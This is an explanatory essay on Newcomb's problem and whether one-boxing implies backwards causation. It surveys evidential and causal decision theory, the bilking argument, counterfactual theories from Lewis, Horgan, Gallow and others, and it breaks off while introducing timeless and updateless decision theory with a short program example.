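# Does choosing a decision procedure from outside the universe imply backwards causation in Newcomb's problem?

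## Newcomb's problem and why one-boxing looks like changing the past

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. A predictor studies a person, forecasts what that person will do, and fills a box or leaves it empty according to the forecast. The person then decides whether to take only that box or also take a second box that visibly holds $1,000. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. Philosophers have argued about it since then without agreeing on an answer.

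Taking only the one box (one-boxing) looks sensible because nearly everyone who does it gets a million dollars. But the million is already in the box or it isn't, so a person who gives up $1,000 for the sake of the million seems to be trying to affect something that has already happened. Some defenders of one-boxing reply that a person really chooses a decision procedure, meaning the fixed process that turns their information into a choice. They picture someone outside the world picking the procedure before the world runs, when everything in it is still in the future. Whether this removes the influence on the past or merely hides it depends on what the problem stipulates and on what it takes for one event to cause another.

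### The order of events

An unusually explicit version of the problem comes from Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. Five things happen, in this order:

1. The player spends a short while in an examination room, where the predictor may measure anything about them that it can measure without altering how they think.
2. The player leaves, and the predictor forecasts their choice from the examination and perhaps from their history.
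3. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if it expects the player to take that box alone, and nothing if it expects the player to take both. It puts $1,000 in a transparent box either way. After this nobody can alter the contents.
4. The player enters a second room and deliberates for as long as they like, with pencil and paper if that helps.
5. The player takes the opaque box or both boxes, and keeps the money.

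There are four possible results:

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor in this version is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. It is right with the same probability, R, about one-boxers and two-boxers, and the player knows R. The player cares only about the money from this one round, so nobody one-boxes to build a reputation. The player must also deliberate at length after the boxes are filled. If they did all their thinking before the forecast, that thinking could influence the forecast through ordinary forward causation, and there would be no puzzle.

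Neal adds a condition that most statements of the problem leave implicit, that the player must not know anything about themselves that reveals how accurate the forecast is in their own case. He shows why the condition is needed by criticizing a story from Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019). In the story, an oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and her classmates loudly scorn one-boxing. She can therefore work out before choosing that Cassandra expected her to take both boxes and left the opaque one empty. Since she learns nothing more about the box from her choice, she may as well take the $1,000, and the story is not a real Newcomb problem, which requires the choice itself to be informative to the player.

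### Two ways of rating the choice

Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an act by how good the world is likely to be, given the news that you perform it. Someone who learns that they are about to take one box should think the box full with probability R. Someone who learns that they are about to take both should think it full with probability 1 − R. So, in dollars:

V(one box) = R × 1,000,000

V(both boxes) = (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

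With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing has an expected value of $11,000. If R is the predictor's accuracy, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever R × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, which simplifies to R > 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough because the prize in the opaque box is a thousand times the prize in the visible box. If it were only ten times as large, the threshold would rise to 55%.

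People's intuitions need not follow that arithmetic. Nozick thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right, and he presumed that everyone would take both boxes if it were only 60% accurate. But Neal, who favors taking both boxes in cases of this kind, thinks many people would still take only one.

Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an act only by what it would bring about, holding fixed whatever it cannot affect. The player cannot affect the contents of the box. Let p be the player's probability, whatever it happens to be, that the box is full. Then:

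U(one box) = p × 1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

For any fixed probability p that the opaque box is full, two-boxing has an expected value $1,000 higher than one-boxing. If p is one half, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000; if p is 0.99, they are worth $990,000 and $991,000. The player doesn't need to know p, because taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing.

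The two calculations use the same payoffs and the same facts about the predictor. They differ only in that EDT lets the probability of a full box vary with the act under consideration, and CDT does not. One-boxers point out that people who calculate their way end up richer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports the usual reply, which is that the problem is unusual because it rewards irrationality, and that even someone who wins a million would have done better by taking the other box too. That reply is hard to fault if the contents stay the same whatever the player does. So one-boxers need to explain why they may let the probability vary, and an influence running from the choice back to the prediction would explain this.

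### What would count as backwards causation

Backwards causation is a later event being a cause of an earlier one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) distinguishes this from changing the past, which is what people in conversation usually object that one-boxing would require. Changing the past would mean making a box that was empty at noon have been full at noon, which is a contradiction. Serious defenders of backwards causation claim only that a later event might help to make the past what it was all along. Forward causation works the same way, in that someone who lights a fire tonight helps to make the only future there is rather than replacing one future with another.

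In Newcomb's problem, the coherent hypothesis would be that the player's choice at five o'clock is part of the reason the predictor forecast it at noon. Leslie (1991) observes that there would be no paradox if players knew this. CDT would then recommend one-boxing, as EDT does, because one-boxing would cause the million to be in the box, and under CDT all of an act's effects count, including earlier ones. Two-boxers suspect one-boxers of reasoning as if the choice affected the prediction while denying that it does.

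A different causal story fits the same facts. The player's state at the time of the examination (temperament, habits of thought, opinions about puzzles) leads the predictor to its forecast, and it also leads the player, later on, to the choice. An earlier factor that produces two later events, and so makes them correlated, is a common cause. The two stories look like this, with arrows running from cause to effect:

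```
BACKWARDS CAUSATION

   choice  ---->  prediction  ---->  contents of the box


COMMON CAUSE

                    +---->  prediction  ---->  contents of the box
   earlier state  --|
                    +---->  choice
```

In both diagrams the choice is correlated with the prediction, so it is good evidence about what is in the box. A long run of correct forecasts is therefore consistent with either diagram. Correlation without causation is also common in cases with no exotic predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Heads on one toss is evidence of heads on the next, though the tosses don't influence each other. The entry also describes medical versions of Newcomb's problem. Suppose a gene gives people both a taste for some food and, years later, a disease. Eating the food is then evidence that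 a person has the gene, but avoiding it doesn't change whether they have it and means giving up food they would enjoy.

For Newcomb's problem as usually told, the common-cause diagram is plainly the intended one, because an examination comes first and the predictor uses it. Nozick said in 1969 that he would not consider influence backwards in time, and Neal cites that passage when he rules it out of his own version. But Nozick allowed in his note that such influence might be the only basis for defending, in some situations, a choice to turn down the dominant act. He also conceded that someone who grants that there is no influence on the past may still feel that there is.

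### The bilking argument

The best-known attempt to show that backwards causation is impossible is the bilking argument, which Max Black published in 1956. It concerns a later event A that supposedly causes an earlier event B. Ask Philosopher's *Bringing about the past* (2014) describes the procedure: someone waits to see whether B happens, then prevents A if it has and makes sure that A happens if it has not. Nothing seems to stop a determined person from doing this every time. If they can, A happens only when B has not, so A was never the cause of B.

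In Newcomb's problem, the bilker would look into the opaque box once its contents were fixed, then take both boxes if it held a million and only the opaque box if it was empty. Neal notes, about versions in which both boxes are transparent, that the predictor cannot be right about such a person. But bilking requires knowing about the earlier event before the later one happens, and the standard player can't see into the opaque box. A player who wants to defy the prediction therefore doesn't know which choice would do so.

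This helps the defender of backwards causation somewhat, but Black's argument requires only that someone could interfere in principle, and a third party might see what the player can't. George Schlesinger imagined a perfect judge who inspects the boxes after they are filled and before the player chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a clear case of bilking if the judge tells the player what is inside. Schlesinger thought the judge's knowledge did the same damage even if the judge kept quiet. The encyclopedia calls this hard to follow, which is reasonable, since a silent judge gives the player nothing to act on. But if the judge does tell the player, the forecast becomes one of the causes of the choice, and the two are no longer related as they were in the original problem. That altered case is therefore weak evidence about a case in which nobody looks.

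The bilking argument has more general weaknesses too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that successful sabotage shows only that A did not cause B on the sabotaged occasions; events like A might still cause events like B on others. Or perhaps, if A really does cause B, every attempt to prevent A after B has occurred will fail for some ordinary reason. That sounds strange for an act as easy as picking up a box, but less strange for processes that people don't control. Michael Dummett, who did most to make backwards causation respectable, described a chief who dances so that his tribesmen will have been brave some days earlier, a case that is harder to bilk than it looks. Dummett thought such stories made sense only if there were limits on what the agent could know. Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, defends the same conclusion without those limits, and holds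 that bringing about the past is conceptually no more problematic than bringing about the future.

Even if the bilking argument fails and backwards causation is coherent, that is no reason to believe it occurs in Newcomb's problem. The examination already explains the predictor's success using only forwards causation, and a coherent hypothesis can still be very improbable. *Lewis and the Price of Time Travel* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about time travel, finding it improbable by the standards of David Lewis, the philosopher who had defended its possibility. A one-boxer who relies on backwards causation adopts an improbable hypothesis to explain something that has a simpler explanation, and most one-boxers would rather avoid doing so.

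### Counterfactuals, interventions and decision procedures

To do without it they have to say what it means to compare the two acts, given that the player will perform only one of them. The comparison involves a counterfactual, a claim about what would have been the case had something been different. Robert Stalnaker's theory of 1968 counts such a claim as true if its second half holds in the nearest possible world where its first half holds, that is, in the world most like ours apart from the supposed difference. In a letter to Lewis in 1972 he proposed using these claims to calculate expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes the proposal as

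EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) × u(A & S)

where the sum runs over the possible states S, "A > S" abbreviates "if I were to do A, S would obtain", and u is the value of doing A in that state. The EDT formula has the probability of S *given* A in the same place. Because the player's act doesn't cause the forecast, Stalnaker took the probability that the predictor would have forecast one-boxing, if the player were to one-box, to equal the plain probability that it forecast one-boxing. Two-boxing then wins by $1,000 again. The step relies on keeping the past the same while imagining a different act, and some philosophers have denied that one should always do so, preferring "backtracking" counterfactuals on which a different present would have had a different past.

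Interventions give a more mechanical way to ask whether the choice affects the prediction. Intervening on a variable in a causal model means setting its value directly, regardless of its usual causes. Arbital's *Causal decision theories* describes CDT's version, which takes the universe as it will be at the moment of acting, changes only the physical act, and runs the laws of physics forwards. On the common-cause diagram, this means erasing the arrow from the earlier state to the choice and setting the choice to "one box" or "both boxes". The prediction stays the same because no arrow leads to it from the choice. On the backwards-causation diagram, the same operation would change the prediction. Interventions therefore distinguish two hypotheses that both fit a record of correct forecasts, and on CDT's version of the test, one-boxing has no effect on what is in the box.

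However, erasing that arrow in the test detaches the act from the person who performs it. The player in the imagined alternative has the same temperament and way of reasoning as before, but takes one box anyway, as if somebody else had moved their hand. Yet the predictor forecast the choice by studying that way of reasoning. One could instead intervene earlier and change the player's decision procedure before the examination. (When theorists picture the agent as a computer program, they call the procedure its source code.) If the new procedure is to one-box, the predictor will probably forecast one box and the player will later take one, so both effects come after the change that caused them.

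An upstream change of this kind is compatible with CDT. If the predictor is 99% accurate, CDT's own method gives an expected value of $990,000 for a one-boxing procedure installed before the examination and $11,000 for a two-boxing procedure. EDT gave the same figures for the acts, but here they measure ordinary causal effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise that causal decision theorists can accept, in which a rational person who sees the problem coming should cultivate a disposition to one-box, even though the act of one-boxing is irrational when the time comes. On this view, someone who faces the boxes without having prepared should take both.

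The truce leaves out the player in the deliberation room. The predictor has already examined them and acted on what it found. They can still reason and choose a box, but they cannot change the decision procedure they had before noon. Anyone who tells this player to one-box because they are really choosing a procedure must therefore explain where that choice takes place. If it takes place in the room at five o'clock, it comes after the forecast, just as the choice of box does. Moving the choice outside the universe is meant to avoid this, since a person out there could pick the procedure before the forecast was made. But the player is inside the universe, so it remains to be settled whether anything still affects the past when they choose a decision procedure and not merely an act.

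## Whether a different choice would have meant a different past, 1969 to 2006

Suppose the laws of nature are deterministic, so that the laws and the complete state of the world at any one moment allow only one future. If a player takes both boxes at five o'clock, then the laws and the state of the world at noon, or a billion years ago, guaranteed that choice. If the player had taken one box instead, either the world would have been in a different state all along, or something would have broken a law of nature along the way.

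A different choice about whether to pick up a spoon would also have required a different past or a broken law, but usually nobody cares which. In Newcomb's problem, the money depends on it. With a different past, the predictor might have examined a one-boxer and filled the box, whereas with the same past and a broken law, the box holds whatever it actually holds. Replacing the act with a decision procedure doesn't avoid the question, because a player who had entered the examination room with a different procedure would also have needed a different past or a broken law, only earlier.

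### Lewis's small miracle

David Lewis gave the best-known answer in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979). He began by observing that counterfactuals are vague. Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* illustrates this with an example from Frank Jackson. Two people stand on top of a building with no safety net below. One tells the other, "If you jumped, you would die." The other replies that they don't want to die, so if they jumped, there would be a net and they would live. Neither seems wrong. The first keeps the missing net fixed, while the second keeps their own caution fixed and reasons backwards from the jump to what must have led up to it.

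Reasoning backwards in this way is backtracking. Lewis accepted backtracking readings in special contexts but excluded them from the standard one, which, like Stalnaker's theory, looks to the nearest possible world. He judged nearness by four rules, in descending order of importance:

1. Avoid large, widespread breaches of our laws.
2. Match our world exactly over as much of space and time as possible.
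3. Avoid even small, local breaches of our laws.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate resemblance in particular facts.

A player takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. To work out what would have happened if they had taken only the opaque box, we look for the nearest possible world in which they do. In one candidate, our laws hold everywhere, and determinism then requires the past to differ from ours all the way back, so no period of it matches ours exactly. In another, history matches ours exactly until just before the choice, when a few neurons fire in breach of our laws, which Lewis called a small miracle, and the player takes only the opaque box. Exact match matters more than avoiding small breaches, so this second world is nearer. In it, the predictor has already forecast two boxes and left the opaque one empty, so the player gets nothing.

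If a player actually takes one box and finds the million, the same procedure leads to a world in which they take both boxes and get $1,001,000. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both cases, and Lewis accepted this "no matter how reliable the predictive process may be".

The four rules don't mention earlier and later. Lewis thought they favored worlds that share our past because a tiny miracle is enough to make a world depart from ours, while restoring an exact match afterwards would take a large one that erased every memory, fingerprint and other trace of the act. He did allow a little backtracking over the moments just before the act, so that the player's hand wouldn't jerk suddenly. His verdict on Newcomb's problem therefore requires the forecast to come before those moments. Neal mentions a proposal by Peter Slezak in which the predictor reads a decision from brain activity some 350 to 400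 milliseconds before the player is aware of it. A miracle early enough to produce a natural-looking decision might then be early enough to change the forecast. Neal calls that interval ridiculous because it leaves no time to deliberate. The difficulty doesn't arise with a forecast at noon and a choice at five.

Lewis's account seems to imply that people can break laws of nature. He replied in 1981 that a person may be able to do something even though, if they did it, a law would have been broken. They still could not do anything that would itself break a law or cause one to be broken, because the law-breaking event would come before the act and lead to it. However, a one-boxer can use the same distinction to claim that they can do something even though, if they did it, the past would have been different, without being able to make the past different.

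Lewis analyzed causation through counterfactuals. Roughly, he held that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. If the forecast depended on the choice in that sense, the choice would be a cause of the forecast, and Lewis would have had to admit backwards causation. A one-boxer who accepts the dependence but denies that the choice causes the forecast needs a different account of causation.

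Excluding backtracking also has a drawback. Before choosing, the player might say, "If I were to one-box, the predictor would have predicted it", and might make the corresponding claim about two-boxing. *Two-boxing is irrational* points out that the standard reading makes one of these claims false even if the predictor is never actually wrong. That is an odd thing to have to say in English, where people often use backtracking conditionals.

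### Horgan's case for backtracking

Terence Horgan used Lewis's own distinction to argue for one-boxing in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's Problem* (1981). He agreed that counterfactuals have a standard reading and a backtracking reading, but thought that this decision called for backtracking. On that reading, the nearest world in which the player chooses differently is one in which the predictor is still right, so the forecast differs too. The payoffs for the act that the player did not perform come out as follows:

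| What the player actually does | Lewis: the other choice would have paid | Horgan: the other choice would have paid |
|---|---|---|
| Takes both boxes, gets $1,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Takes one box, gets $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Horgan prefers the backtracking reading because of what the player knows. *Against Newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025), a blog post that surveys Horgan's essays, explains his notion of act-independent knowledge, which is knowledge the player has without relying on evidence about which act they will perform. The player knows in this way that they will very probably act as the predictor expects. They can therefore disregard the outcomes in which the forecast fails, which are $0 and $1,001,000.

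Horgan restated the dispute in terms of what is in the player's power, assuming a predictor who is certain to be right. A two-boxer reasons that the opaque box is either full or empty. If it is full, the player has the power to get $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, and if it is empty, $1,000 or $0, so taking both boxes is better. A one-boxer reasons that the player can perform either act but has no power to falsify the prediction, and so can get either $1,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking one.

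Horgan never found an argument that would force a two-boxer to agree. Answering which reading of counterfactuals leads to better results requires using a counterfactual, and each reading comes out better when that counterfactual is read its way. He called the dispute a stalemate in 1985, and later a "deep antinomy of practical reason", a conflict between two genuine principles of rationality, dominance and expected utility.

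thiagovscoelho objects that the player cannot have the knowledge that Horgan describes. To know "I will act as predicted", the blogger argues, one must know what the prediction was and what one will do, or know some law connecting the two. The law would either leave nothing to deliberate about or cease to be reliable once the player deliberated. But people often know that two things match without knowing either of them. Someone who buys two sealed copies of a newspaper knows that they have the same headline before reading it. A predictor with thousands of successes among players who all deliberated gives similar grounds, and the player's freedom to think things over doesn't remove them.

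John Martin Fischer claimed that the choice of boxes can be separated from the choice of how to read the counterfactuals, because a two-boxer can grant the backtracking counterfactuals and still rely on dominance. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, argues that Fischer's argument fails. If he is right, the usual view stands, that one should take one box if the forecast depends counterfactually on the choice. The question also matters in theology, where *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (1987) defends one-boxing partly to vindicate the idea that God's knowledge of free acts depends counterfactually on those acts.

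Ordinary language is unlikely to end the stalemate, because it allows both readings. Holguín and Teitel, in *On the plurality of counterfactuals*, argue that philosophers who debate whether counterfactuals involve miracles have ignored how much the meaning of a counterfactual varies with context, and they extend the complaint to theories of rational decision. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, warns that CDT, if formulated with counterfactuals, may turn out to be much closer to EDT than it looks. A defender of CDT can stipulate a causal reading on which the past stays fixed, and many do. But the case for two-boxing then depends on a reason for using that reading in decisions. Horgan's opponents must supply that reason, just as he must supply one for using the other reading.

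### Leslie's duplicates

Horgan thought that the contents of the box depended on the act, but not causally. Leslie, in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, tried to say what such a dependence might be. He imagines a deterministic universe with two symmetrical halves, where he meets a double who does whatever he does. Leslie doesn't cause the double's actions. When he sees a snake creeping up on the double, he is frightened by the matching snake behind his own back, and his own fear makes him run. Yet he can make sure that a bird dies in the other half of the universe by throwing a stone at a bird in his own. He calls this "quasi-causing", and insists that it is more than having evidence about what the double will do.

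In Leslie's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs a computer model of the player that develops faster than the player does. The player's choice quasi-causes the model's earlier choice. The predictor sees what the model did and fills the box or leaves it empty, by ordinary forward causation. (Neal instead concludes from a simulation of this kind that the player might be the simulation.) Leslie thinks the player would still have good reason to leave the thousand alone even if voltage irregularities made the model wrong 8% of the time.

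He also explains where he thinks the dominance argument goes wrong. Suppose an actor watches the player and copies whatever they do, with occasional mistakes. The player's act causes the actor's act, so nobody should treat the two as independent. But someone who writes the four possible outcomes in a table can easily conclude that the selfish act is better whatever the actor does. Writing out the table therefore doesn't establish that its columns (the actor's acts) are independent of its rows (the player's acts). Two-boxers can accept this and reply that in Newcomb's problem, unlike in this example, the columns are causally independent of the player's act.

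Quasi-causing works in both directions, so the double also quasi-causes Leslie's throw, and the earlier model quasi-causes the later choice. Without its causal associations, the claim is only the counterfactual that if Leslie threw a stone, his double would too. Lewis would deny it, since a small miracle in one brain would break the symmetry. So Leslie has described a physical arrangement that makes backtracking tempting, but he hasn't given a further reason to adopt the backtracking reading.

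### Schmidt's dwarfs and Drescher's machines

Other one-boxers are willing to call the dependence causal. In *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, Schmidt (1998) describes a classical, deterministic universe that contains dwarfs far smaller than any particle people can detect. On your birthday you find two open boxes on the kitchen table. One has a cheque for £1,000 in it. The other looks empty, but it holds a cheque too small to see, for either £1,000,000 or nothing. If you don't take the £1,000 cheque within one minute, the dwarfs burn it. They have measured the particles in your body accurately enough to forecast your choice 24 hours ahead, and they wrote the tiny cheque accordingly.

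The dwarfs can also push human-sized particles, but only very slightly, and they need at least 24 hours and one minute to produce an effect that people would notice. They therefore cannot tell you what the tiny cheque is worth before you choose, which makes bilking physically impossible. The delay also rules out causal loops in which someone prevents their own birth, because if your choice influences the past at all, the influence reaches back no more than 24 hours, and a message from the dwarfs takes longer than that to reach you.

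Schmidt gives arguments for and against calling this backwards causation. Against it, no matter or energy travels into the past, and no continuous path leads from the choice to the earlier cheque. The choice and the cheque also have a common cause in the earlier state of the particles. Schmidt dismisses that last point because any two events in a deterministic universe have a common cause, the state of the whole universe at some earlier time. If having a common cause meant that one event didn't cause the other, there would be no ordinary causation either. But his reply works only against a crude test that counts every common cause. When someone strikes a match and it lights, the earlier state of the universe leads to the flame *by way of* the striking, whereas in the dwarfs' story the earlier state leads to the cheque without going through the choice.

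In favor of backwards causation, Schmidt observes that the player leaves the £1,000 so that the dwarfs will have written a million, and in ordinary life a means to an end is always among its causes. He adds a variation in which tiny robots kill a dwarf if they forecast that the player will take the £1,000. He thinks a player who knows this and takes the money anyway would be convicted of murder, and people hold one another responsible only for what they cause. He concludes that there are two legitimate descriptions. A dwarf technician would say that the state of the particles caused both the player's choice and the killing. Human beings, who can't follow the particles and are interested in what people do and why, would say that the player's greed led to the killing. For human purposes, then, the second description is correct, and there is backwards causation.

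Neal replies that the story contains no backwards causation in the ordinary sense. The intervention test supports him. If something outside the dwarfs' calculations had changed your mind in the last minute, the tiny cheque would have stayed as it was, because the dwarfs had written it the day before. No dwarf or human in the story could carry out such an intervention, but their inability doesn't make the choice a cause of the cheque. Neal also objects to the one-minute limit, joking that if the argument needs it, the paper refutes itself, since Schmidt must have thought for longer than that to write it. This objection is easier to meet, because the forecast comes a day before the deadline and Schmidt could have let the player read the instructions several hours earlier.

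Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, defended one-boxing in *Good and Real* (2006) without claiming that the choice causes the forecast. He treats a chooser as a machine that works out what would follow from each available act and then performs the one with the best results. Even if the machine is deterministic, its calculation matters because it causes the act. Drescher infers that acting for the sake of an outcome need not be futile, even if the outcome is inevitable.

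Drescher applies this to the past as well as the future. Given deterministic laws, there is some extremely complicated condition that the universe met a billion years ago if and only if you raise your hand now. If you wanted the universe to have met that condition, it would be sensible to raise your hand, even though nothing would travel back in time. Drescher thinks choices should be based on means-end connections of the form "if I did this, that would be so", some of which aren't causal. He thinks taking one box and finding it full are connected in this noncausal way, and he recommends leaving the $1,000 even when both boxes are transparent.

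It is hard to say which non-causal connections count as reasons for a choice. In the medical version of the problem, people who avoid the food tend to lack the gene, but hardly anyone thinks this is a reason to avoid the food. Drescher needs a rule that counts the connection with the predictor but not the one with the gene, and he gives considerations and examples more than an exact rule.

### Defining causes by their usefulness

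Schmidt's argument from means and ends is close to a general theory of causation that the philosopher Huw Price has developed since the 1980s. *The philosopher's paradox*, the paper with the Cassandra story, lists Price with Dummett and Horgan among the defenders of one-boxing. Price and Peter Menzies proposed in 1993 that an event A is a cause of a distinct event B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective means by which a free agent could bring about B. On this kind of agency theory, we find causation in the world because we act on it. If taking one box is an effective way to get a full box, it causes the box to have been full, and CDT recommends it.

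To apply the definition, we have to know what makes a means effective. One answer is that a means is effective if the end is more probable, from the point of view of someone deciding, given that they adopt it. EDT rates acts by this standard, so the agency theorist has assumed something like EDT and then derived a causal claim from it. Using CDT's standard instead would make the definition circular, because CDT already relies on the notion of a cause. Two-boxers can fairly complain that the theory gives them no independent reason to think the choice causes the forecast.

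Price, partly in work with Yang Liu, asks in reply why a rational agent should be guided by causation if it is quite separate from usefulness to agents. Two-boxers usually answer that an act is useful because of the difference it makes, and that making a difference is causing something. One-boxers of Price's kind would rightly object that this assumes the point at issue, but their own definition of causation assumes it too.

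The theory does at least separate Newcomb's problem from the medical cases. The usual way is the "tickle defense", which thiagovscoelho reports in Arif Ahmed's version. If a predisposition makes people smoke only by making them like the idea of smoking, then someone who already knows they like the idea learns nothing more about the predisposition from smoking. For that person, abstaining doesn't make good health more probable, so an agency theorist need not call it a cause of good health. The same argument fails in Newcomb's problem, which stipulates that nothing the player knows bears on the predictor's accuracy. One-boxing can therefore count as causing the forecast without every correlated act counting as a cause. But "backwards causation" then means little more than that one-boxing is a good way to get the million, since the player sends no influence back to noon that a two-boxer had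 overlooked.

### Gallow's attempt to keep both the past and the laws

Lewis's small miracle also causes trouble for people who agree with him about Newcomb's problem. Gallow published an attempt to do without it in 2022. Suppose that you actually choose option a in a deterministic world. He points out that four claims about choosing otherwise all seem true:

- No law of nature would have been violated.
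- The initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
- Something or other would have been different.
- If two things would have been the case, then so would anything that necessarily follows from them together.

These claims can't all be true, because given determinism, the same initial conditions and unbroken laws imply that everything would have been the same, including your choice. Lewis gave up the claim about laws, while Cian Dorr, in 2016, gave up the claim about initial conditions and held that the past would have been slightly different all the way back.

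Dorr's view doesn't automatically favor one-boxing, because the past differences he has in mind are microscopic and show up on a human scale only around the time of the choice. A predictor who relied on interviews and brain scans would presumably have missed them and made the same prediction. This reasoning doesn't apply to Schmidt's dwarfs, because they measure particles. The claim that the past would have been different is therefore separate from the claim that the prediction would have been different, and a one-boxer needs the second.

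Both ways out lead CDT to strange advice about certain bets, which Gallow adapts from Ahmed. You are certain that there are no miracles, and you must choose one of these:

| | There is no miracle | There is a miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

Bet a is obviously better for someone who is certain that there are no miracles. But if Lewis is right, CDT recommends bet b, because it pays a dollar more than bet a whichever one you take. If you take bet a, you win $10, but had you taken bet b, there would have been a miracle and you would have won $11. If you take bet b, you win $1, but had you taken bet a, there would have been a miracle and you would have won nothing. Dorr's view leads to the same mistake if "there is no miracle" is replaced with "the initial conditions were such-and-such".

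Gallow wants CDT to recommend bet a in both cases. He evaluates counterfactuals by intervening on the choice in small causal models. One model contains the choice and whether there is a miracle. The choice doesn't influence whether there is a miracle, so there would still have been none had the choice been different. Another model contains the choice and the initial conditions, which would also have been the same. In the usual Newcomb's problem, the choice doesn't influence the forecast either, so the forecast stays fixed and two-boxing still gets $1,000 more, without a miracle.

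Gallow avoids contradiction by not allowing a single model to contain the choice, the laws and the initial conditions. The variables in a correct model must be able to take any combination of values, and these three can't, because the actual initial conditions and unbroken laws rule out every choice except *a*. So Gallow rejects the fourth claim on the list. On his theory, the laws would have held and the initial conditions would have been the same, but the theory doesn't determine whether both would have been true together.

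It therefore gives no verdict on bets about the conjunction either. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes such a case, in which you must affirm or deny that certain deterministic laws L hold and that the universe began in state P. You have strong evidence for both and want to speak truly, so affirming seems right. But if L and P together guarantee that you affirm, then had you denied them, one of them would have been false and your denial true. If they guarantee that you deny them, then had you affirmed them, one of them would have been false, and so would your affirmation. Counterfactuals about the conjunction thus give you no reason to prefer affirming. Gallow accepts that such cases are unclear but doubts that they count against CDT.

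Schwarz (2023), in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, raises eleven objections. One concerns a package of bets. You are confident that there are no miracles and that the initial conditions were C. One bet pays $1 if there is no miracle and costs you $1 if there is. Another pays $1 if the initial conditions were C and costs you $1 otherwise. Gallow's theory supports accepting each. A third bet combines them, and Schwarz asks how it could be unclear whether to accept the third when it is equivalent to the other two. (The payoffs he lists for it, $2, $1 and $0, aren't quite the sums of the others, which would be $2, $0 and −$2. The objection survives the correction.)

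Gallow replied in the comments that a bet on two things together can be bad even when separate bets on each are good. Suppose you place a bet by flipping a coin. It may be reasonable to bet that the coin won't land heads, or that it won't land tails, but not that it will land neither way. This is true, but the bet on "neither" pays nothing when only one of the two conditions holds, so it isn't the sum of the other two bets. Schwarz's package is a sum of separate bets, so the coin example doesn't count against it. Gallow said he liked the argument and was still undecided.

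Schwarz also objected that two correct models of parts of the world should fit into one larger model. In that larger model, setting the choice to something other than *a* would have to produce different initial conditions, a broken law or a logically impossible combination. Philosophers have defended each of these, but Gallow's proposal was meant to avoid all three. Gallow answered that the complete set of correct models could represent the world's causal structure even if no single model did. On his view, then, a player who wonders what would happen if they chose differently can get an answer about the laws and an answer about the past, but cannot combine them into one complete history in which they make that choice.

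## Choosing the output of a computation: timeless, updateless and functional decision theory, 2009 to 2018

Drescher had left one-boxers needing a rule that would count a player's connection with the predictor but disregard the connection between a habit and a gene. From 2009 onwards several writers, most of them outside academic philosophy, proposed one. A good predictor works out where the player's reasoning leads, so the forecast and the choice are results of the same computation. The connection between a gene and a habit involves no such shared computation. The player should therefore choose the best output for the computation, given that it returns the same output wherever it runs.

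### From acts to outputs

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) took up Nozick's challenge to one-boxers to explain what distinguishes Newcomb's problem from the medical cases. In Yudkowsky's version of those cases, a gene causes both a liking for chewing gum and fatal throat abscesses, and chewing gum gives a little protection against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of an abscess, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without the gene, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewers as a group still die more often than non-chewers, because most chewers have the gene.

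A follower of CDT would make an unbreakable resolution to one-box before the predictor examines them, but would see no point in resolving to give up gum, because the resolution wouldn't remove the gene. So the two cases differ even by CDT's standards, provided the resolution comes early enough.

Yudkowsky also redefined the decision to help a player who is already in the deliberation room. His theory treats it as the output of an abstract computation, which may run in several places, rather than as an event in one person's brain. That output, like the sum of two numbers, does not occur at a particular time.

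Wei Dai had by then posted a version that is easier to write down, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with source code S. The algorithm receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Dai treats the universe as a program, P, that runs S as a subroutine. The algorithm finds every place where P calls S with input X. For each possible Y, it works out how P would run if S returned Y, then returns the Y whose run it ranks highest.

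Dai's own example is a different problem, but Newcomb's problem takes only a few lines in the same style:

```
def P():
    prediction = S("choose your boxes")    # noon
    if prediction == "one box":
        opaque = 1000000
    else:
        opaque = 0

    choice = S("choose your boxes")        # five o'clock
    if choice == "one box":
        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + 1000
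```

This predictor makes its forecast by running the player's code, so it is never wrong. An agent that reads the program finds two calls to S with the same input. If S returns "one box", both calls do, and the program ends with $1,000,000. If S returns "both boxes", it ends with $1,000. The program could end with nothing or with $1,001,000 only if S returned different answers for the same input, which a fixed function can't do. So the agent returns "one box".

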